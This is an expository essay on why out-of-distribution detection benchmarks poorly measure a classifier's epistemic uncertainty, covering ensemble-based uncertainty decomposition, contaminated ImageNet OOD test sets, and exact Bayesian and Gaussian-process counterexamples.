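# Why out-of-distribution detection benchmarks are weak tests of epistemic uncertainty

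## What epistemic uncertainty is and how OOD detection came to test it

A classifier is a machine-learning model that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of labels. It can spread those probabilities across several labels for two reasons. The first is that the input is ambiguous, such as a smudged handwritten digit that may be a 4 or a 9. This is called aleatoric uncertainty, and it remains even for a perfect model because the same input can carry different labels. The second is that the model has not learned enough about inputs of that sort. This is called epistemic uncertainty, and more data could reduce it.

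Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili would give each answer a probability of one half, as they would for the coin. A dictionary would resolve the uncertainty about the word, but no reference book would resolve it for the coin. Hüllermeier and Waegeman also use an example from earlier work by Kull and Flach, in which a weather forecaster can be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or can offer 20% as a best guess from little data.

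The terms "epistemic" and "aleatoric" uncertainty are older than deep learning. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) traces them to risk analysis and reliability engineering, and credits Senge and colleagues with bringing them to machine learning in 2014. The source of a model's uncertainty may not matter much if the model must answer every question. It matters more when the model can decline to answer or when someone can collect more labels, because new labels reduce the model's ignorance but do little about noise in the data.

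The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can shift because, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out, what counts as reducible depends on what one holds fixed. For example, two classes may overlap when a model is given one feature of each object but separate cleanly when it is given a second. Adding the second feature then removes uncertainty that had counted as aleatoric.

### Measuring ignorance as disagreement

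A single network's prediction of 50% cat and 50% dog doesn't show which kind of uncertainty it reflects. To represent epistemic uncertainty, a method needs more than one candidate prediction for the same input.

Bayesian inference supplies them in principle. It starts from a prior, a distribution over the model's parameters before any data arrive. It multiplies the prior probability of each parameter setting by the probability that setting gives the training data, then rescales the products to sum to one. This gives the posterior, the distribution over models or parameters given the training data. Nobody can compute it exactly for a neural network of realistic size, so practitioners sample from approximations.

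The deep ensemble is a popular and much simpler approach. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, train several networks on the same data, five by default, and average their predictions. The networks differ only because each starts from different random weights and processes the data in a different order. Both approaches produce a short list of label distributions for each input, which is why Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, treat them alike.

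Such a list is a rough version of what a second-order predictor outputs, which is a distribution over label distributions instead of a single label distribution. Some networks produce this distribution in a single pass. Related methods output a credal set, a convex set of label distributions that remain plausible.

The usual way to turn the list into a number runs through entropy. For a label distribution p with probabilities p₁ to p_K, the entropy is

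H(p) = −Σ p_k ln p_k.

It is 0 when the distribution puts everything on one label and reaches its maximum, ln K, when all K labels are equally likely. Now take M ensemble members with predictions p₁ to p_M, and let p̄ be their average. Then

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(p_m) + mutual information.

The left side is the total uncertainty of the averaged prediction. The first term on the right is the expected entropy, which measures how unsure the members are individually and represents the aleatoric part. The remainder is the mutual information, a common measure of epistemic uncertainty, which captures how much plausible models disagree about an input's label. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017) interprets the terms this way for Bayesian neural networks. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (2024)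 applies the decomposition to second-order distributions in general and describes it as widely used.

Two-member ensembles with two labels, cat and dog, show what the split does.

| Probability of "cat", member 1 and member 2 | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 | 0 | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 |
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.10 |
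| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two ensembles have the same averaged prediction, 50/50, and therefore the same total entropy. In the first, both members predict 50/50, so the decomposition attributes all the entropy to noise. In the second, each member gives a different animal a probability of 1, so the decomposition attributes all the entropy to ignorance.

As the last row shows, two members that are certain of the same label have a mutual information of 0, whether or not the label is right. Low mutual information can therefore reflect agreement without knowledge, since networks can agree for poor reasons. de Mathelin, Deheeger and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification via Weight Entropy Maximization*, trained a deep ensemble on a toy problem with two crescent-shaped classes in the plane. All its members learned similar boundaries, so they agreed confidently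 even in corners that held no training data. A formula for epistemic uncertainty is therefore only as good as the collection of models it is applied to, and its results need to be checked.

### No answer key

Estimates of epistemic uncertainty are harder to check than accuracy. We can measure a classifier's accuracy by comparing its answers with the labels in a test set. But an ordinary dataset has only one label per image, which doesn't show whether the image was ambiguous, let alone how uncertain a particular model should have been after training on a particular dataset.

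Lakshminarayanan and colleagues noted that "ground truth" uncertainty is usually not available. Paplhám and colleagues point out more specifically that common epistemic scores estimate regret, the expected error of a predictor at an input minus that of the best possible predictor there, and that single-label data do not contain it. Researchers therefore evaluate uncertainty estimates by how useful they are for three other tasks. In selective prediction, a model abstains on its most uncertain inputs so that it makes fewer errors on the rest. In active learning, the model picks the examples that people should label next. In out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, uncertainty is used to identify inputs from outside the training distribution.

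### How the benchmark works

In-distribution (ID) inputs come from the distribution that produced the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs come from a different distribution. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found in *OpenOOD v1.5* that even influential papers had not formally defined OOD, and they provided a definition. Roughly, a distribution is OOD if nearly all of its probability lies in regions where the training distribution has practically none. For example, a picture of a car is OOD for a dataset of labelled animals.

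An OOD detection benchmark mixes ID and OOD inputs and measures whether a score tells them apart. The version that Zhang and colleagues built around CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck, goes like this:

1. Train a classifier on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images.
2. Gather other public datasets whose classes lie outside the ten, and take out images that overlap with them. This removed 1,203 images from one dataset, Tiny ImageNet, and 1,305 from another, Places365.
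3. Hold back some images of both kinds for tuning, and make sure that the OOD classes in this validation set do not return in the test.
4. Compute the uncertainty score for each of the 9,000 remaining CIFAR-10 test images and for each OOD test image. The class labels of the images play no part in this step.
5. Measure how well the score ranks the OOD images above the ID ones.

The usual measure for the last step is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of OOD inputs caught against the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged, over all possible thresholds. The area under it is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher uncertainty score than a random ID input, with ties counted as half.

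Suppose three ID images score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and two OOD images score 0.3 and 0.5. Pairing each OOD image with each ID image gives six pairs. The OOD image at 0.3 scores higher than two of the ID images, and the one at 0.5 scores higher than all three. The OOD image therefore scores higher in five of the six pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.83. A score that ranks at random gets 0.5 on average, and a perfect one gets 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing them all by a thousand would leave it at 0.83.

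Benchmarks often also report FPR95, the share of OOD inputs accepted as familiar at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs. A lower value is better. With 1,000 ID images, the threshold lets 950 pass. If 60 of 400 OOD images also pass, FPR95 is 15%. Zhang and colleagues instead treat OOD as the class to detect, so their FPR95 is the share of ID images wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD images.

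Results depend heavily on the choice of OOD dataset. Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the training classes, and far-OOD inputs clearly differ from them. For CIFAR-10, the near group consists of CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which also show specific objects, while the far group contains digits, textures and scenes. Because ImageNet has a thousand varied classes, Zhang and colleagues could not separate near from far by meaning. They sorted the datasets by how difficult they were for existing detectors, so the "near" label partly reflects difficulty.

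Semantic shift introduces classes the model never learned, while covariate shift changes the appearance of known classes, for instance through blur. In the earlier *OpenOOD* (2022) benchmark, near-OOD sets differ from the training data only by semantic shift, and far-OOD sets add an obvious covariate shift.

Zhang and colleagues count a blurred image of a dog as ID if dogs are one of the training classes. In their "full-spectrum" test, a detector loses points if it ranks such images as more unfamiliar than images of new classes. This makes sense for a detector of new classes, but less obviously for a measure of epistemic uncertainty, which may be high for blurred dogs if the model was never trained on blurred images.

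### Why it looked like a good test

There is a serious case for using OOD detection to evaluate epistemic uncertainty. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, a software package and benchmark for uncertainty methods, call an input from a distribution the model has never seen "the prototypical case of ignorance". If a method does not report high uncertainty when an animal classifier is given a picture of a car, there is little reason to trust it on subtler gaps in a model's knowledge.

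The definition of epistemic uncertainty also seems to support the test. In *An out-of-distribution discriminator based on Bayesian neural network epistemic uncertainty*, Ancell, Bennett and colleagues (2022) argue that OOD inputs should have high epistemic uncertainty because training on them would have reduced it. This fits the meaning of "reducible" if "more data" can include data from the other distribution, but more data from the original distribution might not help. De Mathelin and colleagues describe an "out-of-distribution uncertainty" that can remain large even with infinitely many training examples, because complex models that agree everywhere on the training domain can still disagree outside it.

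A method also scores better on the benchmark if it separates the two kinds of uncertainty. A smudged digit that could be a 4 or a 9 has high entropy even though it is in-distribution. A score based on total uncertainty may flag it as OOD, while mutual information should stay low if all the ensemble members agree that it could be either digit. Wang and colleagues give a version of this argument when they explain why OOD detection suits epistemic scores.

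OOD detection is also a practical test. It needs no extra labels, only a second dataset, and public datasets are plentiful. It tests behavior outside the training domain, which ordinary validation misses. In the toy experiments of de Mathelin and colleagues, four methods gave almost the same uncertainty on the training domain, and so would have had similar validation scores, but behaved very differently outside it.

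OOD detection also produces visible differences between methods. Wang and colleagues computed six epistemic measures from the same sets of predictions and averaged the results over six families of models trained on CIFAR-10. In selective prediction, the measures were nearly tied, with average areas under the accuracy–rejection curve between 0.976 and 0.982. When the task was to separate CIFAR-10 from SVHN, a dataset of digits, average AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.83. Larger gaps make a benchmark convenient for comparing methods, but they need not reflect differences in how well the methods measure epistemic uncertainty.

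### From softmax confidence to epistemic uncertainty

The OOD detection benchmark did not begin as a test of epistemic uncertainty. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits the term "out-of-distribution detection" to *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016). Earlier work on anomaly detection for deep classifiers had often relied on poor or proprietary data. Hendrycks and Gimpel instead repurposed existing datasets and proposed AUROC as one of the measures.

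Hendrycks and Gimpel's score was the largest probability in the output of a single ordinary classifier. They used no posterior or ensemble and did not try to isolate epistemic uncertainty. With this score, a CIFAR-10 classifier separated its own test images from photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 95%, and a classifier of handwritten digits separated digits from typeface characters with an AUROC of 85%. But the digit classifier also gave random noise an average confidence of 91%. Hendrycks and Gimpel concluded that these probabilities are misleading as direct measures of confidence but still rank inputs well enough for detection, which was their goal.

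At about the same time, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used the set-up for a different purpose. They proposed two tests of whether a network "knows what it knows". One was calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, and the other was the network's response to foreign data. For the second test, they trained on handwritten digits and tested on letters, then trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10. They acknowledged that they had no access to the true conditional probabilities, but expected predictions on unseen classes to be closer to uniform. As they added networks to the ensemble, the entropy of its predictions on the letters rose much faster than that of Monte Carlo dropout, a rival method that switches off random parts of one network at prediction time.

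That experiment measured the entropy of the averaged prediction, which is total uncertainty rather than epistemic uncertainty alone. Among the letters, the members' predictions agreed most on "I", which looks like the digit 1. The experiment counted every letter as an unknown class, even though some resembled the digits the networks were trained on.

Later work kept the two-dataset design and used it to test explicitly epistemic scores. By 2026, Hofman and colleagues could describe OOD detection as most commonly a proxy for the quality of epistemic uncertainty. In their benchmark, they train a standard image network on ImageNet, compute epistemic uncertainty for in-distribution and OOD images, and report AUROC. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (Hofman, Löhr and colleagues, 2026) lists competitive OOD detection among the results supporting a more computationally efficient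 way to build credal sets. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) is mainly about language models, whose training data are so vast and so rarely disclosed that it is unclear what would count as OOD for them. It runs the OOD test on image classification instead.

Some papers now report OOD detection results alongside doubts about the test. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) uses OOD AUROC to assess credal sets and, in the same passage, cites an argument by Li and colleagues that the task is misspecified for supervised models, whose uncertainty is about labels rather than where an input came from. *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026) includes a table of OOD AUROCs but rejects the benchmark for its own purposes, because the ignorance it studies comes from imprecise labels on inputs that all share one distribution.

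The dispute is about an inference that is easy to miss because it usually takes half a sentence. A method gives higher scores to one dataset than to another, and the reader infers that it represents ignorance well. Wang and colleagues write that stronger OOD detection suggests more informative uncertainty. Conversely, Hofman and colleagues take the low AUROCs of one family of networks as evidence for existing criticism of how those networks represent epistemic uncertainty.

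For either inference to hold, the model must have high epistemic uncertainty about the foreign images and little about the familiar ones. The score must also separate the two sets because of that difference, not some other difference between the datasets. An AUROC of 0.95 is evidence that a score separates two datasets. It is evidence that the score represents epistemic uncertainty well only if these conditions hold, and the benchmark checks none of them.

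## ImageNet test sets that contained the objects they were meant to exclude

A high OOD detection score is evidence about a model's epistemic uncertainty only if the OOD images contain no objects from the model's training classes. In several widely used benchmarks, many of the OOD images did contain such objects. These benchmarks use ImageNet-1K as the in-distribution data. It has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, including hay, mushroom and sea lion. Researchers usually build the OOD set by taking another image collection, removing the categories that seem to match an ImageNet-1K class, and treating everything left as OOD.

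Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, checked 400 random images from each of the common test sets by eye for objects left from the ImageNet-1K classes. They counted an image as OOD only if it showed no such object, even in the background. This was no stricter than the assumption the benchmarks already made. They ignored unclear images, which made up at most 6.7% of any sample.

| Test set | Where its images come from | Share showing an ImageNet-1K object |
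|---|---|---|
| Places | 50 categories of scenes | 59.5% |
| Species | Living things photographed by users of the iNaturalist website | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | ImageNet-21K | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | ImageNet-21K | 41.6% |
| COOD | ImageNet-21K | 38.2% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | ImageNet-21K | 32.1% |
| 360OpenSet | An earlier edition of the ImageNet challenge | 26.9% |
| Textures | 47 kinds of visual pattern | 25.6% |
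| ImageNet-O | ImageNet-21K | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | Open Images, checked by human labellers | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 110 plant species | 2.5% |

With samples of this size, each percentage could be off by about five points, which leaves the overall picture intact.

Categorical contamination, one of two kinds that Bitterwolf and colleagues distinguish, occurs when a whole category in the test set overlaps with an ImageNet class. Places has a category for hayfields, for example, and ImageNet-1K has a class for hay. The largest group in Species is fungi, most of which fall under the ImageNet class "mushroom".

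Contamination is incidental when a category doesn't overlap with ImageNet's classes but some of its photographs show ImageNet objects. For example, a picture of the sky may include a plane, a picture of a table knife may include a plate, and a "striped" texture may be a zebra. Removing overlapping categories leaves these images in the test set. Earlier researchers had removed four categories from Textures, including "honeycombed" and "cobwebbed", but about 20% of the remaining images still showed ImageNet objects.

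ImageNet-21K is a particularly risky source of out-of-distribution images. It has more than 20,000 classes and contains ImageNet-1K. Both datasets take their classes from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges concepts in a tree, and an ImageNet-21K class can sit above or below an ImageNet-1K class in that tree. Some classes also overlap without being linked in the tree. "Police dog" is neither a parent nor a child of any other dog class, but its pictures mostly show German shepherds, which have their own class in ImageNet-1K.

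### How a better model gets a worse score

Bitterwolf and colleagues illustrate the problem with two classifiers, a strong Vision Transformer and the weaker ResNet-50. Both treat an image as familiar if the largest class probability exceeds 38%. One test image shows an empty desert road with a pole beside it. The Vision Transformer confidently identifies the pole, which is an ImageNet class, so the benchmark records a failure to detect an OOD image. ResNet-50 gives no class a probability above 38%, so the benchmark records a successful detection.

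In another image, a flying fox hangs in front of some oranges. The flying fox is OOD, but the oranges belong to an ImageNet class, and the Vision Transformer identifies them. ResNet-50 wrongly predicts "squirrel monkey", but its confidence is low enough that the benchmark counts this as a success too.

The stronger model has learned what poles and oranges look like, so it should have little epistemic uncertainty about them. An accurate measure would therefore assign low uncertainty to both images, which would lower its score on the benchmark.

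To measure the effect, Bitterwolf and colleagues tested a Vision Transformer before and after removing the contaminated images. They scored each image by its largest class probability and by its Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the image's internal features lie from those of the training classes. The results are in FPR95, where lower is better.

| Test set | Score | FPR95, all images | FPR95, cleaned |
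|---|---|---|---|
| Places | Largest class probability | 59.5% | 39.9% |
| Places | Mahalanobis distance | 58.3% | 32.0% |
| Species | Largest class probability | 66.2% | 40.7% |
| Species | Mahalanobis distance | 49.5% | 16.3% |

Both scores were much better than they had seemed. On Places they had looked nearly equivalent, 1.2 points apart, but cleaning widened the gap to 7.9 points. With ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, and the largest class probability as the score, cleaning also lowered FPR95 from 77.1% to 51.0% on SSB-hard and from 51.2% to 38.5% on Textures. For one strong detector on Species, more than 85% of the images counted as errors did contain an ImageNet object.

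Contamination affects AUROC in a way that is easy to calculate. AUROC is an average over OOD images, so the score for a mixed test set is the weighted average of the scores for its parts. If a share c of the images is contaminated, then

AUROC(all) = (1 − c) × AUROC(clean) + c × AUROC(contaminated).

Two hypothetical detectors illustrate the effect of the 59.5% contamination of Places. The better detector has an AUROC of 0.95 on the clean images. It scores the contaminated images exactly like ordinary ImageNet images, which is arguably correct and gives an AUROC of 0.5. The weaker detector gets 0.85 on the clean images and 0.80 on the contaminated ones, because it misses most of the ImageNet objects in them.

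- Better detector: 0.405 × 0.95 + 0.595 × 0.50 = 0.68
- Weaker detector: 0.405 × 0.85 + 0.595 × 0.80 = 0.82

The weaker detector wins by a wide margin, although it is worse on every image that belongs in the test.

Removing the contaminated images reversed some rankings in Bitterwolf and colleagues' detailed results, but the gaps in the following example are small. On the full Places sample, a Vision Transformer trained only on ImageNet-1K had a lower FPR95 than BiT-m, a slightly more accurate network pretrained on ImageNet-21K (71.6% against 74.3%). On the cleaned sample, BiT-m had the lower rate (56.9% against 58.8%). Only about 150 clean images remained, so gaps of this size could be chance. There is stronger evidence that contamination makes detectors look worse and hides differences between them than that it often reverses their ranking.

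### Four attempts at a cleaner test

Bitterwolf and colleagues concluded that building a clean and difficult test set requires checking the images by hand. An automatic filter would have to recognise hard OOD images reliably, which is the same problem that the test poses.

They therefore built NINCO, short for "No ImageNet Class Objects". They first chose candidate classes, more than half of them from Species, and rejected any that fitted even one of the names of an ImageNet class. For example, they rejected Sumatran orangutans because the ImageNet class is also called simply "orangutan", even though its Latin name refers only to the Bornean species. They kept northern elephant seals, which lack external ears and so don't belong in the sea lion class.

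The three researchers then inspected every image. They displayed a classifier's top five predictions next to each one to help them keep the thousand ImageNet classes in mind. They removed any image in which an ImageNet object was even partly visible, and any they were unsure about. This left 5,879 images in 64 classes. They also released the 2,715 clean images from their audit of the older test sets.

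ImageNet-OOD is larger, with about 31,800 images in 637 classes, and every image was also inspected. But the images come from ImageNet-21K, and *ICONIC-444* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) objects that many modern networks are pretrained on that collection. Such a network may have been trained on similar images, which could inflate its score. Some NINCO classes also occur in ImageNet-21K, and Bitterwolf and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet-21K did not help noticeably more on those classes than on the others. This is some reassurance about NINCO, but it doesn't rule out inflated scores on a test set drawn entirely from the pretraining data.

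Krumpl and colleagues, who also consider NINCO too small, avoided web photographs for most of their own dataset, ICONIC-444. It contains 3.1 million images of small objects in 444 classes, such as grains, nuts, sweets, glass and stones. A prototype industrial sorting machine photographed each object once, in free fall against a blue background. To prevent contamination, the team ran one class at a time and cleaned the machine after every run.

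Krumpl and colleagues defined four tasks, which range from telling apart seven kinds of almond product to classifying 324 kinds of food. In each task, the near-OOD images show food classes that the model was not trained on, and the far-OOD images show things that are not food. Both groups come from the same machine as the training images. A third, "extreme" group comes from outside collections such as Places365 and Textures. The team tested 22 detection methods and concluded that detecting even the far and extreme images remains an unsolved problem.

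The most recent of the four sets uses ImageNet's labelling errors as test images. An earlier project, ReImageNet, had relabelled all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and left 2,597 without a class. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) reviewed these images in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*. Two annotators judged each image independently, using a language model's description, a reverse image search and pictures of the most similar ImageNet classes. If they disagreed, a third annotator joined them, and all three had to agree.

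Only 655 images passed as OOD, including one of a Denison barb, a freshwater fish labelled in ImageNet as an electric ray. Another 962 images contained an ImageNet object, and the rest were too unclear to use. The ReImageNet annotators, who were looking for ImageNet objects, had explicitly marked 474 images as showing none, but 197 of those (42%) did show one.

### When the source gives the answer away

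Rozumnyi and colleagues looked for foreign images inside ImageNet because NINCO and ImageNet-OOD take theirs from outside the process that produced ImageNet-1K. Such images may differ from the familiar ones in ways unrelated to their content, such as the camera, framing or image compression. A detector could score well by detecting this covariate shift, without detecting that an image's class is new. The far-OOD sets of the first *OpenOOD* benchmark have such a shift by design.

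Fi-ImageNet-1k takes its familiar and foreign images from the same source, and it is a much harder test. Rozumnyi and colleagues paired EVA02-L, the most accurate of their ImageNet classifiers, with 21 detectors. The lowest FPR95 they reported was 16.9% on NINCO, 18.8% on ImageNet-OOD and 65.0% on Fi-ImageNet-1k. Sampling error cannot explain a gap this large, since the margin for 655 images is less than four points either way.

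The gap does not show how much the older scores depended on the images' source, because the images differ in more than their source. Human checkers once accepted every image in Fi-ImageNet-1k as a member of an ImageNet class, so each image probably resembles that class closely. More than half show a close relative of the original class, such as a different breed of the same animal. Close relatives are hard to detect in NINCO too. Bitterwolf and colleagues' best detector accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals as familiar, often confusing them with sea lions, and 84% of donuts, which it confused with bagels.

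The mixture formula also gives a lower bound on the AUROC for the contaminated images alone. With EVA02-L, the best AUROC on the full Places set was 0.946. Even if the detector was perfect on the 40.5% of images that are clean, its AUROC on the contaminated images must have been at least (0.946 − 0.405) / 0.595, or about 0.91. This means the detector scored a random Places image with an ImageNet object in it as more out-of-distribution than a random ImageNet image at least about nine times out of ten.

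A detector that responded only to new classes would score close to 0.5 on those images, as the better detector did in the illustration. Some of the difference may be because the objects are small or half hidden, which makes them unusual examples of their class. But a difference would also be expected if the detector were responding to the source of the photographs.

### One classifier, many scores

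Even without contamination, a detection score depends heavily on which foreign images the tester picked. The results for EVA02-L show this clearly because the classifier and the familiar images stay the same. The table covers two detectors: ViM, which combines a network's internal features with its class outputs, and Mahalanobis++, a refinement of the Mahalanobis distance. Rozumnyi and colleagues list only the winning detector for each test set, so two entries are upper limits.

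| Detector | Test set | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| ViM | iNaturalist plants | 0.998 |
| ViM | Places | 0.946 |
| ViM | SSB-hard | 0.927 |
| ViM | Species | 0.884 |
| Mahalanobis++ | OpenImage-O | 0.988 |
| Mahalanobis++ | NINCO | 0.967 |
| Mahalanobis++ | Textures | 0.941 |
| Mahalanobis++ | Fi-ImageNet-1k | at most 0.842 |
| Mahalanobis++ | ImageNet-1K-OOD | at most 0.833 |

ViM is almost perfect on the plant images but makes many more mistakes on Species, although both sets come from iNaturalist. Contamination probably explains part of that difference, since it affects 2.5% of the plant images and 57.0% of Species. It cannot explain the low score on Fi-ImageNet-1k, whose makers checked every image. An AUROC of 0.95 therefore means little unless we know which out-of-distribution images were used in the test.

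The best detector also varied by test set. Five detectors had the highest AUROC on at least one of the 15 sets, although Mahalanobis++ had the highest on eight.

A detector that does well on unfamiliar photographs can still fail on other kinds of unfamiliar input. Bitterwolf and colleagues also built 17 sets of simple synthetic images, including plain black, white and grey ones, and counted a detector as failing a set if it accepted more than 10% of the images as familiar. ViM, the Mahalanobis distance and the relative Mahalanobis distance did well on natural photographs with suitable networks, but each failed several of the synthetic tests on at least 21 of 26 networks. With a pretrained ConvNeXt, the Mahalanobis distance did well on NINCO but accepted every black image, which is an input that a covered or broken camera could produce.

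Even within a single dataset, results can vary with how researchers divide it into training and test images, according to Urrea-Castaño, Segura-Kunsagi and colleagues (2025) in *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework*. They recommend repeating the test over several splits, each holding out a different group of OOD classes.

### Uncertainty benchmarks still use the old sets

The contaminated test sets remain in use. For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues chose SSB-hard and NINCO as near-OOD sets, and iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O as far-OOD sets. They describe removing overlapping images for CIFAR-10, but not from SSB-hard or Textures. Their selection has become a standard one. For example, *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) lists SSB-hard at its full size of 49,000 images, alongside NINCO, which it describes as free of contamination.

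The uncertainty benchmark of Hofman and colleagues follows the same pattern. For ImageNet, they average the AUROC on SSB-hard and NINCO into a near-OOD score, and the AUROC on iNaturalist and Textures into a far-OOD score. They describe the full versions of SSB-hard (49,000 images) and Textures (5,640 images in 47 categories). Although they mention that NINCO comes with cleaned versions of older test sets, they do not report using them.

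If the shares from the audit apply, and a perfect detector treats contaminated images like ordinary ImageNet images, SSB-hard would lower its near-OOD average to about 0.90, and Textures and iNaturalist would lower its far-OOD average to about 0.93. Real detectors' averages would probably fall less, because they score many contaminated images as somewhat unusual, as the calculation for Places suggests. But differences of a few hundredths between methods in these averages could come from how they score ImageNet objects in images that were meant to exclude them.

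The full sets are still useful because the cleaned versions are small. They come from samples of 400 images and average fewer than 250 images each, which makes small differences between methods hard to detect. As a reasonable compromise, Rozumnyi and colleagues report results on the full sets and, separately, on all 2,715 cleaned images pooled.

### What remains after cleaning

Cleaning a test set ensures that the images marked as OOD show something outside the known classes, but it doesn't establish how uncertain a particular model should be about them. A detector that classifies a Galápagos fur seal as in-distribution has clearly failed at detection, but it is less clear that the classifier's estimate of its epistemic uncertainty is too low. The classifier must choose from a thousand labels, "sea lion" is probably the closest, and training on more ImageNet photographs would not add a label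 for fur seals.

The images in Fi-ImageNet-1k come from the same collection process as the rest of ImageNet, so they are in-distribution in the ordinary sense, even though their objects belong to none of the ImageNet-1k classes. The same process produced the training images, which probably contain similar labelling mistakes. A network trained on several Denison barbs labelled as electric rays would have learned to give such fish that label, and it could be confident about the next one with little epistemic uncertainty. A detection test would count that confidence as an error, just as it would if the network had never seen such a fish.

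## Exact Bayesian inference that fails to flag unfamiliar inputs

In a Bayesian model, the prior and the data determine the posterior, and therefore how much epistemic uncertainty the model should have about any input, including an unfamiliar one. Exact posteriors still sometimes do poorly at OOD detection, which suggests that it isn't a good test of epistemic uncertainty.

Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021), in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, gave a short argument that exact Bayesian inference can fail to flag unfamiliar inputs. D'Angelo and Henning (2021) later developed it at length in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*. Suppose a model allows only two hypotheses, the functions g and h, which differ at every input. If the training data come from g and their inputs all lie in a bounded region, the posterior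 will put practically all its weight on g after enough data. Since g has a value at every input, epistemic uncertainty then vanishes far from the data as well as near them.

Suppose g is always 1, h is always −1, and each observation has normally distributed noise with variance 1. After ten observations, the posterior weight on h is typically about two in a billion. The tiny remaining disagreement is the same at every input, so familiar and unfamiliar inputs get identical scores and the AUROC is 0.5, even though the inference is exact.

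Neural networks can represent far more than two functions, but this flexibility alone doesn't guarantee that the networks that fit the data will disagree elsewhere. The data rule out functions that fit badly at the observed inputs, and how the remaining functions behave at other inputs depends on the prior. In a Bayesian neural network, the architecture and the prior over the weights together determine the prior over functions.

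### A straight line through the origin

An invented regression problem shows how badly an exact posterior can do at detecting unfamiliar inputs. The model is f(x) = wx, a line through the origin with unknown slope w. The prior for w is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise variance is also 1. The training inputs lie between 2 and 3, and their squares sum to 99, as they would for about sixteen inputs near 2.5.

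In this model, the posterior precision of w (one over its variance) is the prior precision plus the sum of squared inputs divided by the noise variance, which gives 1 + 99 = 100. The posterior variance of w is 0.01 and its standard deviation is 0.1, so the standard deviation of f(x) is 0.1|x|.

| Inputs | Posterior standard deviation | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar, from 2 to 3 | 0.2 to 0.3 | – |
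| OOD, from 4 to 5 | 0.4 to 0.5 | 1 |
| OOD, from −1 to 1 | 0 to 0.1 | 0 |

The model detects one OOD set perfectly and does as badly as possible on the other. An equal mixture of the two would give a score of 0.5. The model has the same correct posterior in all three cases.

The low uncertainty near zero is also justified. Every line the model allows passes through the origin, so an error in the slope hardly matters there. If the model's assumptions hold, the average regret at x, measured in squared error, is 0.01x², which equals the posterior variance. If the true function were curved, the model could be wrong near zero despite its low uncertainty, but the cause would be the assumption of a straight line, not the inference.

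### Gaussian processes and the shape of uncertainty

To study neural networks without approximating the posterior, Henning and D'Angelo turned to Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs jointly follow a normal distribution. A kernel, k(x, x′), gives the prior covariance between the values at two inputs. With training inputs x₁ to x_n and noise variance σ², the posterior variance at a new input x* is

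Var f(x*) = k(x*, x*) − k*ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k*.

Here K is the matrix of kernel values between the training inputs, k* is the list of kernel values between x* and each training input, and I is the identity matrix. The first term is the prior variance, and the second is how much the data reduce it. For the straight line, the kernel is xx′, so the prior variance is x*². The data remove 99% of it, which leaves x*²/100, as before.

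For a given kernel and noise level, the variance depends on the training data only through the positions of the inputs, not their labels. This makes it easy to see when the variance will be high for unfamiliar inputs.

D'Angelo and Henning measure epistemic uncertainty by the square root of this variance instead of by mutual information. When the noise variance σ² is constant, the choice doesn't affect AUROC, because mutual information is then ½ ln(1 + Var/σ²), which ranks inputs in the same order.

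The variance is well suited to detection if the kernel is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel,

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2ℓ²),

where ℓ is called the length scale. The prior variance is 1 everywhere, and the covariance falls quickly with distance. With one training point and a noise variance of 0.02, the posterior variance is 0.02 at that point, 0.64 one length scale away and more than 0.999 three length scales away.

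Each training point thus reduces uncertainty only near itself. D'Angelo and Henning compare this with kernel density estimation, which estimates a distribution by placing a smooth bump on each data point and adding them up. The posterior variance is roughly a constant minus the density of the data, so it is high wherever data are scarce.

The comparison is loose, because each bump has a weight that changes with the test input. These weights can be negative, although D'Angelo and Henning state that they never are. For example, with training points at 0 and 1, a length scale of 1 and little noise, the point at 1 has a negative weight when the test input is −1. The main conclusion still holds, because the total reduction approaches zero far from the data.

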